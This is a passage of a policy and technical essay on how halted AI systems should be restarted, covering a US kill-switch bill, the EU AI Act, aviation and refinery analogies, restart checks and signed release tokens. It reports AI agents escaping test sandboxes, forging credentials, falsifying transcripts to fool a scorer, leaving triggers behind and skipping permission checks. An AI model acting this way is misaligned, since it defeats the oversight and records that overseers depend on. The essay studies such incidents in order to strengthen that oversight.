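PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the bill's sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the June directive when they announced the bill. Yet the bill probably would not have authorised that directive, because the four categories mostly concern systems that act against their operators' wishes. Nobody alleged that Fable 5 had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or killed anyone. People had misused it by tricking it into helping them.

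It is less clear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) casts doubt on whether it would, because a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the attack began inside a test. Supporters could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could remove this doubt by stating that a test loses its exemption once it affects outside systems. Another difficulty is that the bill's duties fall on companies that offer their systems to others, and one of the models involved had not been released to anybody.

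TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a different worry for companies that build products on these models, which is that an order could take away something their business depends on. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department, when it writes its rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, including moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The department only has to consider these, so a hospital using a covered model would be wise to arrange its own backup.

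Some people also fear that the duty would slow American companies down. One supporter, quoted in a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, predicts instead that developers able to monitor and stop their agents will "ship faster" and win customers. That may be true, but the release contains no evidence that they would ship faster. A better reply is that the duty would cover few companies. It would apply only if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

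Perez also objects that an order could go only to the company operating the system, not to the firms that supply its computing power or carry its requests. Another objection is that the Secretary would have to wait for an incident, even if serious harm were plainly about to occur.

The bill requires the Secretary to give Congress the reasons for an order, but not to give them to the company, and this gap bears more directly on restarts. Anthropic's first complaint in June was that it had not received details of the concern, and it could make the same complaint under this bill.

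The bill had 12 cosponsors and no recorded votes by late October, according to the tracking page for PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise, he would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

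### Stopping powers in the EU AI Act

Several articles of the European Union's AI Act set binding rules on stopping AI systems. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Most of the Act's heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

| Article | Who acts | Power or duty to stop | Rule about return |
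|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The deployer's human overseer | Can interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure | None |
| 20 | The provider | Must correct a high-risk system that breaks the rules, if necessary by disabling, withdrawing or recalling it | The provider judges its own correction |
| 26(5) | The deployer | Must suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk | None |
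| 79 | The national authority | Can require correction, withdrawal or recall, and restrict the system itself if the company fails to act | Compliance is the goal, but nobody has to certify a restart |
| 80 | The national authority | Can re-examine a system that its provider classed as not high-risk | As under Article 79 |
| 81 | The European Commission | Reviews a disputed national measure | The country must withdraw a measure found unjustified |
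| 82 | The national authority | Can require action on a compliant high-risk system that still presents a risk | The system must no longer present the risk, but no procedure exists for showing this |
| 93 | The European Commission | Can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | None |

Suppose an employer notices that its hiring software is rejecting nearly every applicant over fifty. Under Article 26(5), it must stop using the software and inform the provider and the national authority. If the provider sends an update a week later, the employer may switch the software back on, because the Act doesn't require anyone, including the authority, to agree that the update worked. If the authority had imposed its own restriction under Article 79, the employer would have to wait for the authority to lift it, but the Act gives no timetable for reconsidering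 a restriction once the provider has repaired the fault.

Article 81 is the closest the Act comes to a rule for ending a halt. Much like the petition in H.R. 9917, it deals with measures that were wrong from the start. It does not help a company whose system was dangerous but no longer is.

In other respects the EU procedure is better than what Anthropic faced in June. General EU market rules, which Article 79 incorporates, entitle a company to know the exact grounds for a measure and to be heard. Before requiring a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model, the Commission may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. That might avoid a withdrawal, but there is no similar procedure for reversing one.

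Perez notes that no public authority can use the stop button in Article 14. Authorities act on whether a system can be on the market, though the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use. He adds that the notification duties require companies to notify one another but don't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. An authority asked to approve the system's return would need that confirmation first.

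The duties on providers and deployers in Articles 14, 20 and 26 don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported that month that they will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The authorities and the Commission have had their powers under Articles 79 to 82 and 93 since 2 August 2026, but they will have little to enforce with the powers that concern high-risk systems until the duties begin.

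### Forty instruments and no complete rule for return

Perez looked for rules on stopping in forty laws, standards and company policies. He included instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI and left out older fields of law that also cover it, such as vehicle codes. For each one, he recorded whether it binds anyone to stop an AI system, and by which of three means: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the ability to halt. He also recorded whether the halt would affect the running system, a service, a product's place on the market or a decision to develop a model.

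Seven of the forty contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law deal with a system in operation. The other four mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it. The companies' own safety frameworks allow laboratories to pause work voluntarily but are not binding.

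The proportion depends partly on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots, which closely resemble each other and contain no duty to stop. Counting them as one would raise the proportion from 17.5% to 25% (seven of 28). Perez also says that his list is probably not exhaustive. Neither point affects his finding that none of the instruments he examined fully specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.

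A few countries' rules partly address how a halt should end. Vietnam's authorities may require the reassessment of a system after a serious incident, which suggests that someone should review it before it restarts. China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services require a provider that stops a service because of a major security threat to keep the records. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in a real emergency. Ending a shutdown would be at least as awkward, because a company could receive the request from one ministry and have no obvious office to ask about lifting it.

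Lawmakers may have neglected restarts because they have seen so few. Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. The remaining 241 include product withdrawals and court rulings as well as emergency halts. Because the database records things that went wrong, quiet and successful stops are less likely to appear in it, and the figures can't show how often halts happen in general. They do suggest that lawmakers had little public experience of restarts to draw on before 2026.

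### The published conditions for the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. On 13 March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded the aircraft with an emergency order. The order was to remain in force until the FAA issued another one rescinding or modifying it, so it was clear from the first day who could end the halt.

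The FAA rescinded the order twenty months later, on 18 November 2020. It also published an airworthiness directive, a binding list of what operators had to do before an aircraft could carry passengers again. Operators had to install new flight-control software, which compared readings from two sensors and limited how often MCAS could act. They also had to update the cockpit displays, reroute some wiring, revise the flight manual, test the sensors and make a check flight. A separate FAA document required new training for pilots. The FAA had published the proposed directive for comment in August, and it responded to the comments in the final version.

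After the FAA lifted the order, each aircraft therefore still had to meet the conditions individually before returning to service. The FAA also inspected newly built aircraft itself instead of letting Boeing issue their certificates. The equivalent for the 40 servers would be to check every copy of the agent before it starts, even after the authorities and the approvers have agreed that the repaired version is safe.

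Flyers' Rights, a passenger group, sued the FAA for technical documents that Boeing had submitted, but in 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the FAA's refusal to release them. Outside engineers could therefore read the conditions but could not fully check the analysis behind them. The FAA also relied on Boeing's knowledge. Perez observes that aviation regulators rely on manufacturers as heavily as AI regulators do, but have built institutions for questioning what the manufacturers tell them.

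An AI regulator would have good reason to publish less than the FAA did, because a detailed account of a jailbreak can teach people to use it. That justifies withholding the prompts, but not the conditions for lifting the halt. In June, without revealing how to get past the safeguards, the government could have announced that it would end the controls once Anthropic blocked a described class of request at a stated rate and CAISI confirmed it. It could also have acted quickly. The FAA took twenty months partly because people would be aboard the aircraft and partly because it had to examine physical changes. A software company could hardly be expected to accept the same delay for a narrow jailbreak.

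### Writing the end into the order

Perez proposes that an emergency order to stop an AI system should give its reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. The order should also name the conditions for resumption and the person who may certify that the company has met them, and companies should have access to prompt review. If the June directive had followed this pattern, most of the last column in the table of the Fable case would be public.

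The expiry date stops a forgotten order from lasting for years and makes officials look at the evidence again. But an order can also expire without anyone having found the agent safe. The order on the 40-server agent, for example, could expire because someone in the ministry was on holiday. The company's rules would keep that agent off until the approvers agreed, but a company with no such rule might treat the expiry as permission to restart. A law that lets orders expire should therefore also require the company to make and record its own decision to release the agent.

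The same applies when a court cancels an order. Judges may find that the authority lacked the power to issue it or failed to follow the procedure, but even if they are right, the approvers would not learn from the ruling why the agent used the billing credential.

It's better for the company to decide first. The authority then receives the investigator's file with at least three signatures, and officials can question people who have already read the evidence. If the officials refuse, their reasons go into the file, as an approver's would. Releasing the servers would have to require both approvals, so that neither the authority nor the approvers could start the agent alone.

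## What must be shown before a restart

The approvers for the 40-server agent need evidence on eight points before they sign. The order matters because work on a later point can destroy evidence for an earlier one. For example, an engineer who repairs the half-updated server first may erase the files that would have shown the cause of the fault.

| Check | Acceptable evidence | Result that blocks release |
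|---|---|---|
| Preserve the halted state | Copies of memory, disks, logs and model files, with hashes recorded outside the repair team | A missing copy or a changed hash |
| Establish the extent | A list of every copy of the system and everything it reached, compared with network records | A connection that nobody can explain |
| Find the cause | An explanation that predicts the failure, and a replay that reproduces it | A replay that contradicts the explanation |
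| Revoke exposed credentials | Failed logins with every old credential, and new signing keys | An old credential that still works |
| Repair | The exact change, and a review by someone who didn't make it | A change that deals with only part of the cause |
| Test the repair against the original failure | Enough replays under the original conditions | A recurrence, or too few replays to tell |
| Test for new faults | Serious attempts by other people to break the repaired system | A dangerous fault still open |
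| State the remaining uncertainty | A written list of what nobody knows and how much harm it could do | An unknown that could hide a repeat of the incident |

Cancelling credentials is the only task that must be done ahead of its place in the sequence. The company should cancel the billing credential within minutes of the halt, then use the fourth check to establish whether it has found all the other credentials.

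### The failed restart of 7 July

OpenAI carried out some of these checks before it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again that night. According to OpenAI, responders preserved the package server's storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route agents had used to take control of the server, and restricted the requests agents could send to it.

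The responders had fixed the flaw they knew about, but the agents escaped through another. A search for new flaws might have found it, though that is easier to say in hindsight, since the flaw was in another company's product and was unknown at the time. The extent of the earlier trouble would have been easier to establish. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that as early as late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Rebuilding the server then wiped the message board as a side effect.

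The server was also only part of the cause. During the weeks when the first message board and the internet connection were available, OpenAI was training the agents that would build the second board. It later found that agents had probed its infrastructure increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had reinforced this behavior, which a new server could not remove.

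A better test would have been to run the same model on the same tasks for a day, with the package server's own internet connection cut and every attempt to use it recorded. The model could have passed a test made up of easier tasks, because OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from a group of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

### Preserving the halted state and finding its extent

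A program's memory disappears when the program ends, and that memory may hold the only record of what the agent was about to do. The Internet Engineering Task Force's 2002 guidelines on collecting digital evidence advise starting with whatever will vanish soonest, so investigators should copy memory before disks. They can do this only if the halt command freezes each copy of the agent instead of ending it.

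Investigators shouldn't restart a server just to look at it. In July, agents replaced a trusted program image in OpenAI's package server with one they controlled. If OpenAI's systems had then created or restarted a machine that used the image, they could have automatically fetched and run the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. For the 40 servers, the company should rebuild the agent from a copy whose hash it recorded before the incident.

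The extent of an incident includes any copies that people forgot to halt. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the suspect family of models. On 29 July they shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. The duty engineer's list of 40 copies therefore needs checking against a record she didn't write. If the company rents the model from a provider, the provider's usage records would show any requests from a 41st copy.

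An agent can also leave things behind that act after it has stopped. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside review by METR and Redwood staff, describes agents that set automatic triggers to send information to the message board after their runs ended. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Investigators should check the 40 servers for new accounts and scheduled jobs, even where the agent seems to have behaved well.

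Revoking credentials one by one may not be enough. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's storage. They used it to make a new administrator credential, and the server accepted it. Anyone with such a key can make a new credential each time the company revokes one. The company has to change every key the halted agent could have read, then confirm that credentials made with the old keys no longer work.

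### Evidence the agent could not have written

An agent's transcript, the running record of its commands and their results, is the obvious place to start an investigation, but it may contain false entries. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making the record show one command while running another. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, and by 13 July the agents hadn't found a way to rewrite earlier entries. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators, which is mildly reassuring about their motives, but the false entries would still mislead a person reading the transcript.

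A reviewer who checks only a handful of transcripts could easily miss this. If 7% contain a false entry, a random sample of ten has a 52% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 40 has about a 95% chance. The company has only 40 transcripts from the night of the halt, so it should compare them all with records that the agent could not change.

Network records are the easiest independent evidence to collect, provided that the agent can't access the equipment that keeps them. They show which machine contacted which, when, and how much data passed. They usually don't show what was in an encrypted message, and they can be misleading about the source of a request when an agent sends it through another machine. The July agents got the package server to send their requests, so a record of outgoing traffic would have listed that server as the source.

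Records kept by another organisation are stronger evidence still. OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July partly because it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its own inquiry. The agents had also broken into parts of Hugging Face, so they might have been able to alter some of its records, but changing both companies' records to match would have been much harder than changing one transcript.

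Clean-machine analysis means copying a server's disk to a computer that has never run the agent and examining it there. A compromised server may list its own files incorrectly, because the agent could have altered the programs that list them. The method can find planted files and altered software, but not anything that existed only in memory. It is also slow, so the company might use it first on the half-updated server and the one that used the billing credential, then on any server whose transcript and network records don't match.

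Outside reviewers have no stake in the restart, but they may depend on the company for their data. METR and Redwood's investigators received over a thousand complete transcripts, and they say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* objected that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse the investigators access in future. The objection has some force, although the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI. A bigger limitation for a restart is that the review left out OpenAI's planned repairs, so an approver could use it as evidence of what went wrong but not as evidence that OpenAI had fixed it.

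### Testing the repair

*ARC-2* requires every confirmed failure to become a compulsory test before a system regains its certificate. Otherwise a system could pass a new set of scenarios that happened to avoid its known weakness.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second session of OpenAI's coding agent in a mode that skips permission checks. An outside reviewer might not have called that minor,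 which is a good reason for someone other than the repair team to grade the failures a repair misses.

An agent can also pass a replay only because it no longer has the chance to repeat what it did. Suppose the investigator finds that the billing credential was in a settings file that any program on the server could read. When the agent's usual way of checking a software version failed, it looked for another way, found the credential and used it. If the engineer deletes the file and replays the night's work, the agent will pass because the credential is gone. The replay should include a dummy credential that grants no access and raises an alarm when used.

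OpenAI built a similar trap, or honeypot, from the hardest tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of tests. Astra, the newer model, never did. The test compared two different models rather than one model before and after a repair, and neither was the internal model that did most of the damage in July. It was still a sensible test for deciding whether to run Astra. A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the trap, and the July agents had studied the published paper and code behind their test to work out how it was scored.

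The number of replays matters as much as their design. Suppose the unrepaired agent takes the dummy credential in 12 of 100 replays. If the repair did nothing, each later replay would still have an 88% chance of being clean, and the chance of ten clean replays in a row would be 28% (0.88¹⁰). It takes 24 clean replays in a row to bring that chance below 5%. If the unrepaired agent had taken the credential in only 2 of 100 replays, it would take 149.

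Even 24 clean replays would show only that the repair had probably helped, not that the problem had gone. The agent's failure rate could still be as high as p, the rate at which n replays would have only a 5% chance of all being clean. This means (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is close to 3/n when n is large. For 24 replays p is about 12%, which was the agent's original failure rate, and for 150 it is just under 2%. Both figures assume that the replays are independent and resemble real work.

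A repair can introduce new faults, and testing for them needs different scenarios. For example, an agent with strict new instructions about credentials might stop whenever a login fails and leave servers half-updated. The company should run complete updates on spare machines, including some with broken version checks, and ask people who had no part in the repair to try to make the agent fail.

### When nobody finds the cause

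*Resumption Criteria*, a short checklist for restarting AI systems, includes the condition that the root cause has been "identified and understood". Some investigations never find the cause, and a strict reading would then keep the system off forever. That is acceptable if the system is a convenience, but if people depend on it, investigators may feel pressure to settle on a plausible cause that they haven't established.

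When investigators do not know what caused a failure, it helps if they can at least reproduce it. Replays can then show that a change makes the failure rarer. The approvers should want many more replays than usual, because an unexplained fault may return under conditions nobody thought to include.

A failure that nobody can reproduce is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent misbehaved once in about 2,000 updates. By the formula above, the company would need about 6,000 clean updates to be reasonably confident that the rate is now below 1 in 2,000. At one update per server per week, the 40 servers would take almost three years. Test machines could run the updates faster, but only under conditions that someone had thought to copy.

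If the cause of the failure is unknown, the argument for release has to rest on containment. The approvers would assume that the agent will misbehave again and ask what it could reach. They might accept a release if the network allows connections only to the update source and each credential works on one server for one hour. Blocking only the billing database wouldn't be enough, because they would have no reason to expect the next failure to involve billing. If the agent can't do its job without access to something the company can't risk losing, it should stay off after an unexplained failure.

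### Startup as a hazard

Equipment can be dangerous to start even after a sound repair. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were starting up a unit that made gasoline components. They pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed, safety valves sent it to a drum that vented to the open air, and the vapor exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured. The startup followed maintenance, not an emergency halt, so the case is evidence about the dangers of starting equipment but not about decisions made after an emergency.

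The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, found that the instrument measuring the liquid couldn't register anything above about nine feet. As the level rose to 158 feet, the instrument showed it below nine feet and falling. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Operators could have detected the problem by comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out, but the control display didn't make the imbalance clear. Relying on an agent's transcript has the same weakness, because a single faulty source can make everything look normal when an independent measurement would show otherwise.

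Workers had reported faults in the level instrument before the startup, but managers went ahead without fixing it. BP's policy called for a safety review first, but nobody carried one out. All the dead were in or near trailers close to the drum, and most had no part in the startup.

Federal rule 29 CFR 1910.119, which OSHA enforces, covers processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. It requires a pre-startup safety review for new plants and for existing plants that have been significantly modified. Before the chemicals enter the process, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that adequate procedures are in place and that operators have been trained. The rule also requires written operating procedures for each phase of work, and it lists startup "following a turnaround, or after an emergency shutdown" as a separate phase (a turnaround is a long shutdown for maintenance).

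A plant that restarts after an emergency shutdown without modifying anything therefore needs a startup procedure, but the rule doesn't necessarily require the review. This gap would be a bad one to copy for AI systems, because if the company changes nothing after the 02:10 halt, whatever caused the problem is presumably still there. The approvers should ask for the full set of checks after every emergency halt, even if no one has made a repair.

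Restarting the agent is also risky in itself. Eight servers have updates waiting and one is in an unknown condition, so the first few minutes will be unlike ordinary work. Credentials the agent used before may also no longer work. According to the investigator, the agent originally went looking for the billing credential because a check failed. Revoking credentials could therefore recreate the conditions of the original failure, so the replays should include failed logins.

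### OpenAI's August and October restarts

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the latest models meant for release. OpenAI kept the largest planned run on hold for longer because it first wanted smaller runs and tests to assess the models' behavior, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend).

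| Restart in 2026 | Conditions OpenAI gave | Who judged them met | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, limited internal use, by 20 July | New tests, better training, monitoring of whole sessions, more control for users | OpenAI | Its published examples, but not the full replays |
| Largest training run, 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI | Its general description of the requirements |
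| Training and internal use of frontier models, 1 October | Repaired weaknesses, tighter network limits, improved monitoring and shutdown | OpenAI | One software flaw and its repair |

The August conditions sound reasonable, but OpenAI published no threshold for meeting them. On 18 August it was still gathering evidence, and ten days later it restarted the run. In its 1 September announcement, it reported good results from tests of Astra, including the honeypots, but did not connect them to the decision to restart. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, which suggests that it was deciding case by case rather than declaring the danger over.

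A training run poses a problem that the 40 servers don't, because training changes the model. OpenAI found that, in one run behind the July model, unauthorised communication stayed about as common throughout, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A model could pass every test on the day training resumes and fail them a month later. Approval to resume therefore has to require tests during the run and specify a result that would stop it. OpenAI says it is setting such thresholds. It also now requires monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

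The Tribune quotes OpenAI's account of how its own agents attacked its defences before the October restart. They escaped their test environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers, using flaws that OpenAI then repaired. OpenAI also said it had seen no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitoring. That does not rule out routes that are harder to use or that monitoring would detect. Detection is enough only if someone can stop the agent before it does harm, so an approver would need to know how long stopping it takes.

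One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times, the Brotli project has since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. Outsiders can therefore check that part of OpenAI's account, but not the rest in the same way. METR and Redwood had each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to examine its monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and their work ended seven weeks before the restart. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

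CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards showed that outsiders can check a system before it restarts. Such a check would have been particularly useful in OpenAI's case because the company had already restarted once in July, relying on its own repairs.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic saw no need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. But on 31 August, Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a set of tasks and tools on which a model practises. These halts were narrower than a general pause, and the evidence for ending them should be specific to the activity that was halted. Before a cyber evaluation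 resumes, approvers need to see evidence that it can't reach real organisations' systems. The same model's good behaviour in ordinary use would be little evidence of that.

### Making the case for release

Someone must explain why the evidence from the eight checks justifies a restart. Industries such as nuclear power use a safety case for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea from deployment to development, which includes training. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before training continues. OpenAI had also introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal use.

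A safety case is more useful than a list of passed tests because it must connect each test to a claim. To write one in August, OpenAI would have had to say which results from the smaller runs justified restarting the large one. But a company that writes its own case can leave out awkward evidence, and a well-written argument can be persuasive but wrong. At least one approver should be assigned to argue against the case and given time to examine the underlying records.

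The case for the 40 servers could fit on two pages. Its main claim might be that the agent can install updates without reaching the billing database. The first argument is that the network now blocks the connection. To test this, the engineer tries to connect from each of the 40 servers with a valid test credential, and every attempt fails. The second argument is that the repaired agent leaves stray credentials alone. It was replayed 150 times without a failure, compared with 12 failures in 100 replays before the repair. Each argument has its own test, so a mistake in one doesn't undermine the other.

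Suppose the billing manager then notices that her database's log shows two connections from the agent, while the agent's transcript shows only one. The approvers should refuse to sign, however good the replays look, because the company doesn't yet know everything the agent did. Two days later, the investigator discovers that the recorder misses commands that run in the background. The database log shows that the second connection only repeated the version query, and the network records show that almost no data came back. The engineer repairs the recorder. The investigator then compares all 40 transcripts with the network records again and finds no other gaps.

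The case can now go to the approvers with its remaining uncertainty written down. In conditions like those on the night of the halt, the repaired agent might still try a stray credential up to 2% of the time, and the company would then rely on the network block to stop it.

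## The signed release token and how it is checked

Suppose three of the five approvers read the case for the 40 servers and agree that the agent may run again. Their decision goes into a release token, a short file that a program can check. That program, the gate, withholds something the agent needs, such as its credentials, until the token passes. An email to the operator saying "fine to restart" would not show which version of the agent the approvers meant, and anyone who got into an approver's mailbox could send one.

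### What the token contains

| Field | In the 02:10 example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Halt identifier | The halt at 02:10 on Thursday | An approval for one halt lifts another |
| Software and model hash | The repaired agent's files | Someone swaps in a different version after the approval |
| Evidence hash | The file the approvers read | Someone changes the file afterwards |
| Decision | Release | A signature that only confirms receipt counts as consent |
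| Permitted scope | 40 named servers, with connections to the update source only | The agent restarts with more access than the approvers agreed to |
| Approvers | Head of operations, billing manager, outside reviewer | A stranger signs, or one person counts twice |
| Signing time | 10:20, 11:05 and 14:40 on Tuesday | Someone signs with a key that the company has already revoked |
| Expiry | 18:00 on Tuesday | Someone uses the approval after conditions have changed |
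| Nonce | 7731 | Someone uses the same approval twice |

The halt identifier prevents approvals for one halt from being used to restart the agent after a later one. If the duty engineer sees something new at 15:00 on Tuesday and halts the agent again before anyone has started it, the approvers' signatures are still valid, but they apply only to Thursday's halt. The gate compares the identifier with the latest halt on record and blocks the restart because they don't match. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a paper on controlling groups of cooperating agents, similarly recommends that after a restriction, the group may reuse knowledge it can trust but must reject approvals issued before the restriction. By the same rule, any standing permission the agent had to install updates should have lapsed at 02:10.

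The software hash has to cover everything that shapes the agent's behavior, including its program, model, instructions, tool list and settings. If the company rents the model from a provider, it can't hash the model. It can only record the version name, and the provider might change what runs under that name.

Some of these fields have precedents in American rules on electronic records. eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. An approver might sign only to confirm that she has received the file, and if the token had no decision field, her signature could be counted as a vote for release. § 11.70 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) requires a link between each signature and its record, so that nobody can move the signature to another record. A digital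 signature over the whole token provides that link.

The scope needs to be in a form that a program can apply. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording what a person has authorised an agent to do, stores the purpose in ordinary prose, alongside stricter fields such as whether the agent may send data over the network. It records the authorisation but doesn't enforce it. For the 40 servers, "install updates and stay away from billing" would help an investigator later, but a firewall can't apply it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) comes closer with a signed mandate that lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval from a person, and whether the agent may delegate its permission. The release token could use a similar list to require fresh approval before the agent uses any credential that the token doesn't name.

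### From creation to use

The officer who assembled the file creates the token on Tuesday morning, on a machine the agent has never been able to reach. A program calculates the two hashes, fills in the scope, picks the nonce and writes the fields in a fixed format. If one program put the nonce before the decision and another put it after, the content would be the same, but the hashes would differ and valid signatures would fail. A published standard, RFC 8785, prevents this by fixing the order, spacing and number format.

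Each approver receives the token and the evidence file directly. Her device calculates the file's hash and compares it with the one in the token to confirm that she is signing for the file she read. But she also relies on the screen to show her what she is signing. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point out that a passkey, a signing key held on a phone or similar device, signs whatever data it receives without displaying it. They therefore want trusted code to build the approval screen from the action itself, apart from one marked box for the agent's own explanation. For a release, the screen should be built from the token's fields. If it instead showed a summary written by the agent, or by the team that wants the agent restarted, the approvers could sign for something other than what they saw.

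A company's existing approval button may do none of this. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes (the software that runs agents) and found that none produced an approval record an outsider could verify. In four of the eight runtimes where they could measure whether an approval was tied to the action, what ran could still be changed after a person had approved it.

All three approvers sign identical content, so the signing times can't be part of it, and each signature gets its own time stamp. If the approver's device supplied the time, a thief with a stolen key could write in any time at all. *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes a safer method. The device sends a hash of the signature to an independent time-stamping service, which adds the current time and signs the result. The stamp proves that the signature existed by then, and a thief can't obtain an earlier one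 without also compromising the service.

The operator submits the token at 14:50. The gate makes five checks and stops at the first failure:

1. The token is for the latest halt, and the decision is "release".
2. The agent's files and the archived evidence file still have the hashes in the token.
3. At least three signatures verify, and they come from different people on the gate's own list of approvers.
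4. Each signer's key was valid at the time on the stamp and is still valid now.
5. The token hasn't expired, and nobody has used its nonce before.

The gate must check signatures against its own protected list of approvers. If it used the names and keys in the token instead, a forger could list five invented approvers and sign for three of them.

Once the checks pass, the gate records 7731 as used and then makes the agent's credentials available within the approved scope. If the gate crashes between these two steps, the approvers have to sign again, which is inconvenient but safe. If it released the credentials first, a crash could leave it without a record that 7731 was used, and the token would work a second time. The operator still has to give the start command. The expiry time limits when the agent may start, not how long it may run.

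If each of the 40 servers has its own gate and its own list of used nonces, a single-use token works once on each server, as the approvers intended. The scope names those 40 servers, which prevents the token from also working once on a forgotten test server.

Most refusals will probably have innocent causes. Suppose the repair engineer corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions at 14:45. The hash changes, and the gate refuses the token five minutes later. The gate shouldn't ignore small edits, because it can't distinguish a spelling correction from a deleted "not". The officer has to create a new token with a new nonce and collect the signatures again. The gate should report which check failed so that she doesn't have to guess.

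The gate checks the keys again at the moment of use because a permission can become invalid after it is granted. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested this with agents recovering from failures. In 112 scripted operations, the permission had expired, been revoked or changed, or couldn't be confirmed because the service that confirms permissions was down. A check that relied on the original permission stopped none of these operations, while a check at the moment of use stopped them all. With the later check, all 16 recoveries with valid permission still succeeded, as did all 16 in which the system first replaced out-of-date evidence. These were local tests, so they don't show how quickly a revocation would reach 40 real servers.

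### The Accountability Proof Block

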